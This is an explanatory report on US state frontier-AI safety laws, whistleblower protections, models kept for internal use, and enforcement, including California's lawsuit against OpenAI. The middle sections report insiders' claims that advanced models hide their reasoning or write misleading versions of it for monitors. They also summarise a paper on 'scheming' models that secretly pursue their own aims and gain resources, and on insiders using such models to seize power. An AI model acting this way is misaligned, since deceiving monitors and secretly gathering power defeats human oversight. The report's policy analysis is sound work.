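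Illinois protects the same kind of employee and adds its emergency management agency to the list, but its remedies are weaker. SB 315's penalties do not cover retaliation, and it creates no right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. In California, the employee can sue under SB 53, recover legal fees and ask for a quick court order.

A federal law would cover staff in every state. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers or breaches of federal law. It went to committee and does not appear to have become law. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

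### Models that never leave the company

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills's sources are more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

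Companies could also keep their strongest models for internal use and sell only products based on them, for instance in science or business. This would deny criminals direct access and let the companies keep earning money. But a model can do harm without being on sale, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

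If companies use models internally without releasing them, rules triggered by a release will miss the important decisions. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. OpenAI did not have to publish one on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled. A company could use a much stronger model for years to write code, design drugs or train its successor without ever having to publish a report on it. It would still have to send the state its confidential risk summaries and report serious incidents. It is also unclear what counts as making a model available. Letting customers put questions to a model presumably counts, but selling a drug the model designed presumably does not.

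*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) anticipated much of this debate. The paper comes from Apollo Research, and its authors include Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October. They argue that a company gains most from its best model by using it for AI research, the company's scarcest and most valuable work. Better models help build better ones, so the leading company pulls further ahead and has less reason to share its models with anyone. The most capable systems might never be used outside the company that built them.

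The paper examines two dangers. In the first, a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues its own aims, does the company's research and uses that position to gain resources unnoticed. In the second, AI progress inside the company becomes so fast that it gives the people in control "unconstrained and undetected" power, enough to disrupt democratic institutions. A few people could then try to seize power with a capability governments did not know existed.

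If a company's models could do its research, its executives would also have much less to fear from a staff walkout like the one OpenAI employees threatened in 2023. This scenario is speculative because it assumes that AI can replace most of a company's researchers and that the result would stay secret.

Apollo's researchers propose five measures, and the state laws have since adopted parts of some of them.

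| Proposal | What the state laws require |
|---|---|
| Safety policies that cover internal use, with tests for scheming | Frameworks must cover internal use and models that evade oversight, but no particular test |
| Limits on who may use internal models, and for what | Nothing specific |
| A team and a board to oversee internal use | A description of the company's governance, whatever it is |
| A document on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use, for cleared staff and government agencies | Periodic risk summaries for the state, not necessarily before use |
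| Emergency plans drawn up with governments | Incident reports and a description of how the company will respond |

The disclosures in the fourth row would make the most difference to informal power, because officials would learn that a model exists before a few insiders had used it for months. The proposed board is less promising, because it could hardly restrain executives if they appointed its members. Limits on access protect against theft and misuse, but they also reduce the number of employees who could notice and report a problem.

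The laws barely address the risk of a seizure of power. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control or act without meaningful human oversight. Executives who closely supervised a model while it helped them gain political power would be providing that oversight. Unless their plan also involved such a weapon or a loss of control, a researcher who reported them could not rely on SB 53's provision on catastrophic danger and would have to point to some other breach of the law.

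### Paperwork, burden and enforcement

Industry objected to the burden of SB 53 while it was a bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed it unless it was amended. Legislators first limited the heavier duties to companies with revenue above $100 million, to spare start-ups, and later raised the threshold to $500 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the law.

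The remaining burden on smaller frontier developers is light. They must provide a basic report on each new model and report incidents, but SB 53's penalties for breaking the disclosure rules do not apply to them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The second view seems closer to the truth for now, since a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will nearly always meet California's as well, but it will be less true if more states pass laws that diverge.

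The more serious objection is that the laws produce documents without changing decisions. The California Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. No release decision is known to have changed because of SB 53, and its maximum penalty is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. An attorney general can also compare a company's published commitments with what it did.

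California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also lists deceptive safety claims among the allegations.

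No court has ruled on these allegations, but the suit is the strongest sign so far that a state will act over what a company does with its models before releasing them. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 is useful, because California could have brought claims of deception and public nuisance without it. Nuisance law may also be more powerful than SB 53. It allowed a judge in New Mexico to order changes to Meta's chatbots, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its disclosure rules.

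No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report each year on disclosures from covered employees. Both reports will give combined figures without naming companies, but they should show whether anyone is using the new reporting channels.
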